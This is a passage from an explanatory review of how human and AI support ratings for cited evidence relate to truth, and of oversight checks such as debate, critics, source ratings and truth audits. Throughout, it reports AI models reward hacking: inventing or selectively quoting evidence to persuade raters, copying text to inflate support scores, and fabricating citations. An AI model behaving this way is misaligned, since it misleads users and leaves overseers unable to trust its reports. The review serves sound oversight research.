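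Shared words are a similar clue. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed claims in SNLI used only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the other claims. If the three labels are equally common, a claim with no new words is entailed about 96% of the time, so learning the exceptions would barely improve a model's accuracy.

Training labels can't be the whole explanation, because Verma prompted the models without training them on legal citations. He points to language models' broader tendency to preserve coarse categories and blur finer distinctions. Checking support also takes more work than recognising a topic, since the judge has to find the relevant sentence and compare each part of the claim with it.

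Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the page and to reject passages that were merely on the same topic. On court opinions, they rejected 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but also 1 to 25 points more of the valid citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models reject more citations without making them better at telling wrong ones from valid ones, but this is too pessimistic for at least one model. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 15 points more of the wrong pages and only one point more of the valid citations, although it still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

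### When judges agree with each other

A developer without human labels might compare two judges from different companies and treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) did this to audit citations by AI agents that answered open questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but one agent cited an eye study for a roughly correct figure on the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, judged that 15.9% of the real papers did not support the claims they were cited for, compared with 10.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

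Opus and GLM agreed with a kappa of 0.755 on 118 citations. Jeong also had one person without medical expertise label 50 citations from their titles and abstracts. That person agreed with Opus at a kappa of 0.51 and with GLM at 0.29. The person judged that 6 papers did not support the claim, while Opus rejected 11 and GLM rejected 18. Both models rejected five of the person's six, so they disagreed with the person mostly by rejecting papers the person had accepted.

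The models may have been too strict about borderline papers. Or the person may have accepted papers because they were on the right topic, and an expert might have agreed with the models. Jeong leaves the question open until medical experts have checked the citations.

The comparison may also make the two models look more alike than they are. Jeong chose the 50 citations to include more disagreements and rejections than usual, which tends to lower agreement. GLM rejected 18 and Opus rejected 11, so they must have disagreed on at least seven, and their kappa on these citations can't have been higher than about 0.67. The gap between that and the person's kappa of 0.51 with Opus is too small to mean much in a sample of 50. GLM's much lower agreement with the person is harder to dismiss, and GLM's verdicts produced the audit's headline figure of 15.9%.

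## What happens when a model is trained to win support ratings

When developers use ratings to choose answers, or to train the model that writes them, approval rates measured on earlier answers may not apply to the new ones.

In the earlier example, 70% of a model's claims are true, and raters approve 85% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Suppose training leaves accuracy at 70% but makes the false claims more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them. Out of 1,000 claims:

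| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True claims approved | 595 of 700 | 595 of 700 |
| False claims approved | 90 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Approval rate | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| Approved claims that are true | 87% | 77% |

An overseer who watches the approval rate sees an improvement of nine points. Correcting for raters' errors doesn't help if the overseer still uses their error rates from before training. The corrected estimate of accuracy would be (0.775 − 0.30)/(0.85 − 0.30), or 86%, but the real accuracy is still 70%.

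Support ratings track truth on ordinary answers largely because true claims are easier to support. But a false claim with an equally convincing quotation earns the same reward, so training strengthens whichever kind of claim the model can support more easily. Giving the right answer may be the easier way to score well when the model can work it out, but when it can't, it can still raise its score by making a better case for a wrong answer. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score on a stand-in for the real goal in a way that undermines that goal.

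### Choosing the best of many answers

Reranking can weaken the ratings even though it doesn't change the model. Suppose a system with the original approval rates writes five answers to each question and shows one that raters would approve, if there is one. Suppose also that raters' verdicts on the five answers are independent.

If every answer has a 70% chance of being true, whatever the question, then almost every question gets an approved answer, and 87% of these answers are true. Selection has made the system more accurate, but the other 13% are false answers that raters approved.

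At the other extreme, the model's answers to 70% of the questions are always right and those to the other 30% are always wrong, so choosing among its answers to a question can't make it more accurate. Raters would still approve an answer to 95% of the questions, but only 74% of the approved answers would be true. Real systems fall somewhere in between, so reranking probably makes most of them more accurate, but by less than the ratings suggest.

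GopherCite used both reranking and reinforcement learning. These are the shares of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

| | Factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| First answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of 64, before reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 57.9% |
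| Best of many, after reinforcement learning | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's first answer by about ten points on both kinds of question. Combining it with reranking gave the best result on explanations but not on factual questions, where the gap is within the margin of error. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model's answers more alike, so reranking had less variety to choose from. On explanations, the trained model's answers also became less plausible as the number of candidates grew, apparently because selecting harder for a high score was starting to favour worse replies.

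Nobody measured whether the answers to these questions were correct, so we can't tell how much of these gains came from better answers and how much from more persuasive evidence. The reward model received only the chosen quotation, so it could not penalise a quotation that the rest of the page contradicted. Bohnet and colleagues add that the 80% is hard to interpret because the evaluation kept only 115 of 307 factual questions. Raters could skip questions, and the GopherCite team kept those on which every system had a rating. This filtering matters less for comparing the systems, since they all answered the same questions.

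Bohnet and colleagues used an automatic judge to score 50 retrieved passages and cited the highest-scoring one. In a system that searched for evidence after writing its answer, this left the answers unchanged but raised human support ratings from 55.6% to 59.0%. In the best of their main designs, the ratings rose from 65.5% to 71.4%.

Human ratings of the other systems rose almost linearly with the judge's scores, but both gains from reranking were smaller than that trend predicted. This is probably because picking the top score favours passages that the judge has overrated. A judge that wrongly approves only 2% of useless passages has a 64% chance of approving at least one if it sees 50 of them, much as a model with ten studies to choose from can usually find one that supports a false claim. Bohnet and colleagues therefore reported only human ratings for the two reranked systems and encouraged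 others to keep the judge's role in choosing separate from its role in evaluating.

### Where approval can rise without accuracy

Each kind of mismatch between support ratings and the truth gives a model a way to win approval without being right. Researchers have seen models exploit some of these mismatches, while exploitation of others is only a possibility.

| Opening | What the rater sees | Evidence from models trained or selected for high scores |
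|---|---|---|
| Loose entailment | A passage that backs most of the claim, but not an added detail | Only possible so far, though at least one training reward allows it |
| Selective quotation | A genuine passage in the claim's favour, and nothing against it | Observed |
| Weak sources | A clear statement, with little sign of who wrote it | Only possible so far |
| Unread citations | A well-formed reference or a row of links | Observed for the number of citations, unproven for fake ones |
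| Quirks of the automatic judge | Text copied from the passage, or a sentence that says almost nothing | Observed |

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, illustrates the first opening. The judge that helps set the reward is instructed to call a statement "fully supported" if most of its information comes from the source, so a sentence with one invented date could earn full marks. The judge may be stricter in practice, because the instructions also say that the statement and the source should be almost identical. That strictness would reward copying. A separate 40% of the citation reward depends on the structure of the citations, not their content.

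A reward for citing can also increase citations without anyone reading them. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a reward for producing citations. The number of citations per answer rose about tenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609. On 84 test questions, the trained model produced 12 case names, and all of them passed a check of their form. One, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern. Some of the others may be shortened names of real cases, and nobody has yet checked each one against a case database, so the number of invented cases is unknown.

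In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for the same problem in models that other developers had already released. The study put 900 questions to 12 models. Some had been trained only to predict text, while others had been trained further, including on people's preferences. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before this further training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the further-trained models but not in those trained only to predict text.

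Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that was given only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This shows that a careless evaluator would reward the behaviour, but not that such a reward caused it. Models that have learned to follow instructions may instead produce citations because someone asks for them, whether or not they can supply real ones. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. Naboulsi answers the question in the study's title with "possibly, but not proven".

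### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on training and human judgment. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model read a story or article of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other imitated visitors' votes on the website Chatbot Arena. They also trained another model to code, rewarding it for writing programs that passed two simple tests.

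People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer, could consult the text, and earned twice as much for a correct judgment. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False answers approved | Wrong verdicts overall |
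|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. In the first, the readers were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Wen and colleagues calculated false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the model no longer making its more obvious mistakes on other questions.

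Some of the trained model's tactics would also work on a support rating. In one story, beings called Belphins are robots, but the model answered that they are an alien race, both before and after training. Before training, it backed this answer with a quotation that a reader recognised as irrelevant. After training, it picked fragments of the story that a reader accepted as "the evidence needed". On a question about open-access journals, the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model had also invented evidence before training, but less convincingly.

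As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. So those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seem to have made the wrong answers more persuasive.

There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to support ratings. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Readers had only three minutes with a text that takes most people around 15 minutes to read. They judged whether an answer was correct, not whether a quotation supported it. Because the text determined the correct answer, the experiment is relevant to misreading and selective quotation but can't show what happens when a source is wrong.

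### What a partial replication found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a more serious objection. They found in the experiment's code that neither reward model was given the text a question was about when scoring an answer, and that the model in training was given only about the first 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of these shortened texts lacked enough information to answer the questions. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not detect when it did.

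Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern on the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. The reward went up while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full text, and made other small changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

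They say that reward hacking was absent even in this last test, but they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that accuracy did not rise along with approval, and the near-chance accuracy in this test is little evidence against that finding.

The original researchers told them that the missing information was part of the design, since real raters often can't read a long document either. That is true of many raters, but the paper doesn't give this explanation, and hiding most of the text from the model in training is harder to defend.

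Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead. Readers in the original study approved more of the trained model's false answers, so that study still shows that training can have this effect. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training does, or that the effect is usually this large.

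The disputed design resembles support ratings, since GopherCite's reward model also scored a quotation without access to the rest of the page, though GopherCite itself had long extracts from its sources and couldn't invent quotations. Together, the two experiments suggest that training is most likely to teach persuasion when the model can't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Both conditions hold for obscure questions with partial evidence, which are also the questions where an overseer most needs ratings.

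### A support reward that taught copying

Several projects in 2025 and 2026 trained models directly on automatic support scores. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure. The researchers gave models a question and some retrieved passages, and rewarded each answer by the share of its sentences that an automatic judge rated as supported.

Copying is an easy way to raise that share. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the support rate for copied sentences, *s*<sub>a</sub> the rate for sentences the model writes itself, and *ρ* the share of sentences that it copies. The reward is then

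*R* = *s*<sub>a</sub> + *ρ*(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>a</sub>).

In one dataset, human annotators found 12.2% of models' own sentences unsupported, but only 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a model that copied 75% of its sentences instead of 40% would raise its reward from about 92% to 96%, even if its own writing became no more reliable.

The table shows how training changed Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. Exact match is the share of reference answers that appear in the model's text. An "empty" sentence is one the judge would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

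| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

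Support came close to its maximum while exact match fell by about 18 points. The model mostly became less useful, which a rating of individual sentences can't detect. The fall in exact match doesn't mean that the model made more false statements, because a 14-word answer has room for fewer of the reference answers and a copied sentence is as reliable as its source. Penalising one shortcut led the model to use others, and with the penalty for copying it refused to answer most questions.

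Pham and colleagues then changed the reward. A sentence earned credit only if the model had written it itself, it said more than the question did, and the passages supported it. They also scored each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gained nothing from appearing in a good answer. In tests on four models and five sets of questions, the error rate among the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote rose by a median of 46%, according to judges not used in training. But two other AI judges, which compared whole answers, rated the new answers only about as good as the untrained model's. A false sentence could also still be rewarded if the passages supporting it were wrong.

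### Paying for support only when the answer is right

Support and correctness can also rise together. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on questions that require several linked facts and have a known answer. A correct answer earned 0.7 points, plus up to 0.3 more for the linked facts the agent had identified and supported with citations. A wrong answer earned nothing, however well the agent had supported it.

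They also tried paying the support bonus on every answer, right or wrong. These are the accuracies of their smaller agent (4 billion parameters) on four benchmarks of difficult searches:

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 14.1% | 16.6% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| Correctness only | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
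| Correctness, plus support on correct answers | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| Correctness, plus support on all answers | 13.3% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 40.8% |

On all four benchmarks, the agent did better with the bonus limited to correct answers than with a reward for correctness alone. When the bonus applied to every answer, it did worse than it had before reinforcement learning.

The training method explains much of the difference. It compares eight attempts at the same question and makes the agent more likely to produce answers like those that score above the group's average. If all eight are wrong, a reward for correctness gives them all zero and the agent learns nothing from them. But if support is rewarded even when the answer is wrong, the best-supported wrong answer scores above average, so the agent learns to write more answers like it. Zhang and colleagues note that groups with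 few correct answers are common early in training.

Even the restricted bonus needed more rules to keep agents from exploiting it. Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 cited pages, so that agents couldn't gain by citing huge numbers of them. They also required the supported facts to connect to the final answer. Without that rule, agents got credit for well-supported facts about the wrong things, much as the retail agents had reported the wrong seller's rating. Their accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Raising the weight of the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks.

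Humans checked 164 of the judge's verdicts on support and found 95.1% of them correct. But those verdicts came from ten runs, all by an agent that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the check can't show how accurate the judge was on answers from agents that had learned to get high ratings from it.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) report gains in both report quality and factual accuracy without a known answer for each training question. They trained an agent to write long research reports, rewarding it mainly for meeting lists of criteria and less for things such as good citations. A language model updated the criteria during training, using search results and the agent's latest answers. It could also add criteria against tricks, such as copying text word for word to make citations look more precise. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four report-writing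 benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Accuracy on short factual questions, which this stage of training didn't include, rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

The citation reward probably contributed little to this result, though. When Shao and colleagues continued the same training run with and without it, performance was comparable, and in the main run they used it only for the first 650 steps. They also found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean better benchmark results.

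### The case for rewarding support as well

Rewarding only correct final answers is an incomplete alternative. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) measured how often search agents that other researchers had trained mainly on correctness cited passages that had not produced their sentences. For two of the agents, the rate ranged from 1.6 points below the original model's to 4.3 points above it across four datasets, and none of the differences was significant. A passage can support a sentence without having produced it, so the study doesn't directly test support. But it suggests that learning to answer well doesn't by itself teach a model to cite well. Correctness rewards also need a known answer, which developers lack for most questions people ask.

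The strongest reason to reward support is that it discourages a model from making things up. Suppose that half of the 300 false claims in the original example are inventions with no real evidence, and raters approve 10% of these. The other half have real but misleading evidence, and raters approve 50% of them. Overall, raters still approve 30% of the false claims. If training on support stops the inventions and changes nothing else, 700 of the remaining 850 claims are true. Accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, and the share of approved claims that are true rises from 87% to 89%.

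The false approval rate also rises, from 30% to 50%, because the model no longer makes the errors that raters caught most easily. A higher false approval rate therefore doesn't always mean that training has done harm. The overall approval rate is 79%, almost the same as the 77.5% in the first example, where the model had only become more persuasive. An overseer who sees approval rise to nearly 80% can't tell from the ratings alone whether the model has stopped inventing things or has become better at defending its mistakes.

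## Checks that bring support ratings closer to truth

An overseer needs information from outside the ratings to learn whether a rising approval rate reflects better answers or only more persuasive ones. Raters can do their own research and learn more about the source, a second model can argue against the claim, and experts can check whether the claims in a random sample are true.

### Asking about truth, with evidence as an aid

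Someone who rates whether evidence supports a claim sees only what the model quoted. If the overseer instead asks whether the claim is true, and offers the evidence only as a starting point, the rater can look for what the model left out. Unaided raters are slow at this and often wrong, so Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI assistant could help.

The researchers' AI assistant split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence, picked out exact quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on a verdict. Overall, the assistant was more accurate than the raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the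 time. Using the raters' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the assistant's on the rest raised accuracy from 87.7% for the assistant alone to 89.3%.

The researchers then compared ten groups of raters. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. On the 280 hard sentences, only search results with selected quotations made individual raters significantly more accurate.

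| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but they also led raters to accept its mistakes, which researchers call over-reliance. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not prevent this.

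This supports using evidence as an aid, but it doesn't show that every quotation is safe to rely on. The quotations came from a separate fact-checking model, not from the system that wrote the answer. A model rewarded for getting its own answer approved would probably pick different quotations.

In a further round, the researchers showed the search results and quotations to enough people to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which raised combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In the last round, when raters had more experience, combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with search results and quotations. Showing experienced raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The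 researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested on, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is.

Combining people and AI helped less on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on 1,886 questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, a majority vote of people 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain over the AI alone from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was of little use in identifying those questions.

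Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but a non-significant 5.3 points on the others. The researchers call this over-reliance, but unlike in the DeepMind study, people did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. A more accurate description is that the help did little to expose the AI's mistakes. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

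### Having an opponent look for counter-evidence

Debate can make up for a one-sided choice of quotations. Two people or models argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. If one side quotes a sentence out of context, the other can quote the lines around it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model debate questions about science-fiction stories. Both copies had the story, and each argued for one of two answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

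For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. This is closer to an ordinary support rating, since only one side chooses the quotations. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one advocate, and 88% with a debate.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became less accurate when a more persuasive model argued alone, but more accurate when two such models debated. In a debate, the side with the right answer gained more from being more persuasive. This matters for training, which can make a model's arguments more persuasive without improving its answers.

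Other experiments found no benefit from debate. In two studies, professional writers argued for both a right and a wrong answer to a question about a story, and judges could also consult the story for a limited time. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that quotations chosen for both answers made judges more accurate, but that adding the arguments did not. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and again found no significant effect.

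Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate helped when the debaters were people but not when they were AI models of the time. The AI debaters used less than half as many quotations as the human debaters for the length of their arguments, and 35% of the material they quoted repeated earlier quotations. Human experts arguing alone quoted more densely than those in debates, but their judges were less accurate.

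| Study | What judges could consult | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story, for up to five minutes | 74.8% (quotations for both answers) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only what the debaters presented | 74% (one advocate) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Only what the debaters presented | 80% (one advocate) | 78% |
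| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Only what the debaters presented | 78% (one advocate) | 88% |
| Jain and colleagues, hard sentences | The web | 67.3% (no help) | 64.9% |

Debate has mostly helped judges who couldn't consult the evidence themselves, which suggests that much of its value comes from showing them that evidence. The DeepMind condition was also a weak test of debate. Nobody had trained the assistant to argue both sides, the two sides never replied to each other, and raters were given twice as much text as in the next longest condition. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of unassisted raters, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the arguments.

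In the 2024 study *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an AI judge answered 56.7% of hard questions correctly with one advocate, 62.0% with separate cases for both answers, and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of the improvement came from having both cases, which suggests that the exchange itself adds less. An overseer could provide both cases with less effort than a debate by adding the best quotation against each claim.

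Two recent studies tested debate on people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 claims raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single advocate argued against what people believed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not improve with a single advocate.

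The second result is weaker than it looks because there were only two possible answers, so people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have improved from 41.3% to 50%. Just over half of the gain could therefore have come without anyone learning anything. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

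### When a critic lowers the false approval rate

Debate is most useful to an overseer if it makes judges reject more false claims without also rejecting more true ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured this on programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

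In three of five model pairings, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the running example, where 70% of claims are true and raters approve 85% of the true ones, lowering the approval rate for false claims from 30% to 22% would raise the share of approved claims that are true from 87% to 90%.

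The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge often repeated the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on a critic. They also found that further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough when judging finished answers.

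Training is a harder test because the answers and the critiques both change. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. They used the correct answers only to evaluate the results. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

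With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and held up better. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. But this worked only after the researchers set a limit of up to 150 words on critiques. Before that, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

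A critic can find an error in a mathematical solution by working through it, but most factual questions can't be checked this way. For a new rumour that nobody has contradicted, the critic may have no evidence to quote. Khan and colleagues note that their method depends on verified evidence. Without it, the side with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that the judge couldn't check.

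### Separate source ratings

Debate doesn't help if both sides rely on the same wrong source. An overseer can address this by having raters judge whether a source is reliable separately from whether it supports the claim. When one rating covers both, as in WebGPT, a rejection may mean either that the quotation supported the claim poorly or that the source was unreliable.

Separate ratings also make it easier to divide the work. A specialist can rate a medical journal article once, and the overseer can use that rating for every claim that cites it. If the journal later retracts the article, the overseer can change the rating and find all the approvals that depended on it.

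Whoever rates the source needs to know its author, publisher and date, and whether anyone has corrected or withdrawn it. Warren and colleagues left the sources' names out of their experiment so that people's opinions of particular sources wouldn't affect the results. That concern is reasonable for source ratings too, since people can trust a familiar name more than they should.

The gain from checking sources depends on how many false approvals come from bad sources. In the running example, raters approve 595 true claims and 90 false ones. Suppose 40 of those 90 rely on a wrong source, and a source check catches half of them but also rejects 5% of the true claims because their sources are obscure. That leaves 565 true claims and 70 false ones, so 89% of the approved claims are true instead of 87%. The overseer loses 30 true claims to remove 20 false ones, which may be worthwhile in medicine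 but not for trivia.

Researchers could use the published EXPERTQA labels to check whether fully supported claims are correct more often when the source is reliable. This could show whether the trade-off is usually this poor.

### Showing more of the source

When an extract is misleading but its source is sound, raters need to see the text around the extract. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges could click a quotation to see it highlighted in the story. Judges with quotations were more accurate than judges with only the story, and typically finished in 54 seconds rather than 69. The quotations helped them find the relevant parts of a document they could also read for themselves. Unlike an ordinary citation, the quotations also covered both answers.

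Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built a more elaborate version for answers based on scientific papers. When a reader clicks on a sentence, the tool splits it into claims and lists the passages that support or contradict each one. It takes these passages from all the papers cited in the answer, not only those cited for that sentence. Another click opens the paper at the passage. If the passage merely cites another study, the reader can sometimes open an extract from that study.

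Fifteen postgraduate and medical students each spent ten minutes examining a claim with this tool and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool had been used for each claim scored the rewritten claims for factual correctness. The average score was 4.13 with the new tool and 3.07 with the chatbot, a difference of about one standard deviation.

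The study had only two claims and one grader, and ten minutes per claim is far more than most raters get. The tool searches only the papers the answer cites and the studies those papers cite. It can expose a quotation that misrepresents its source but would miss contrary research that none of these papers mention.

### Truth audits

Even with these improvements, raters will approve some false claims. In a truth audit, the overseer collects truth labels for a random sample of rated claims and measures how often the raters were wrong. The sample has to include rejected claims, because the overseer can't estimate either the true approval rate (*a*) or the false approval rate (*b*) from approved claims alone.

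With these two rates, the overseer can apply the correction described earlier. If *q* is the observed approval rate, the estimated share of claims that are true is

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If raters approve 68.5% of all claims, 85% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, this gives

(0.685 − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.70.

The correction recovers the real accuracy of 70%. But if training raises *b* to 0.60 unnoticed, as in the earlier example, approval rises to 77.5% and the same correction reports 86%. Accuracy is still 70%, and the overseer would get that answer by using the new value of *b*:

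(0.775 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.70.

An audit of support ratings is valid only for answers like the ones it sampled. In Kenton and colleagues' training run without a critic, the judge's accuracy changed throughout training, so error rates measured at the start would soon have been out of date. An overseer who trains systems on ratings needs a new audit after each substantial round of training, and separate audits for systems that make different kinds of mistakes.

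Even with up-to-date rates, the estimate becomes less precise as *a* and *b* get closer. A one-point error in *q* changes the estimate by 1.8 points when *a* − *b* is 0.55, and by 4 points when it is 0.25.

Changes in *a* also matter, and can distort the estimate more than changes in *b*. If *a* falls from 85% to 80% unnoticed, the estimate in the first example drops from 70% to about 64%. If *b* instead rises by five points, the estimate rises only to about 73%. When most claims are true, a change in how raters treat true claims affects more ratings than a change in how they treat false ones.

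Measuring *b* takes many truth labels because only false claims provide information about it. A random audit of 200 claims would contain about 60 false ones, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points on a false approval rate of 30%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 1,100 audited claims.

An overseer who only needs to know how much to trust approved claims can audit those claims directly. If 87% of approved claims are true, labeling 200 of them as true or false would estimate that share to within about 5 points.

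### Combining a few truth labels with many ratings

An audit can also estimate accuracy without using *a* or *b*. If 70% of 200 randomly chosen claims turn out to be true, the system's accuracy is about 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Prediction-powered inference, a method Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, can make this estimate more precise by using ratings of thousands of other claims.

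Let *y* be the share of audited claims that are true, *q*<sub>audit</sub> the share of them that raters approved, and *q*<sub>all</sub> the share of all claims that raters approved. The estimate is

*p* = *y* + *λ*(*q*<sub>all</sub> − *q*<sub>audit</sub>).

The second term corrects for an unlucky sample. Suppose that 68% of the audited claims are true, and that raters approved 66% of the audited claims but 68.5% of all claims. The audit seems to have drawn slightly worse claims than usual, so the estimate should go up, and the weight *λ* determines by how much. In the original method *λ* is 1, and a later version chooses it from the data. For the raters in the running example, the best value is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 69.3%.

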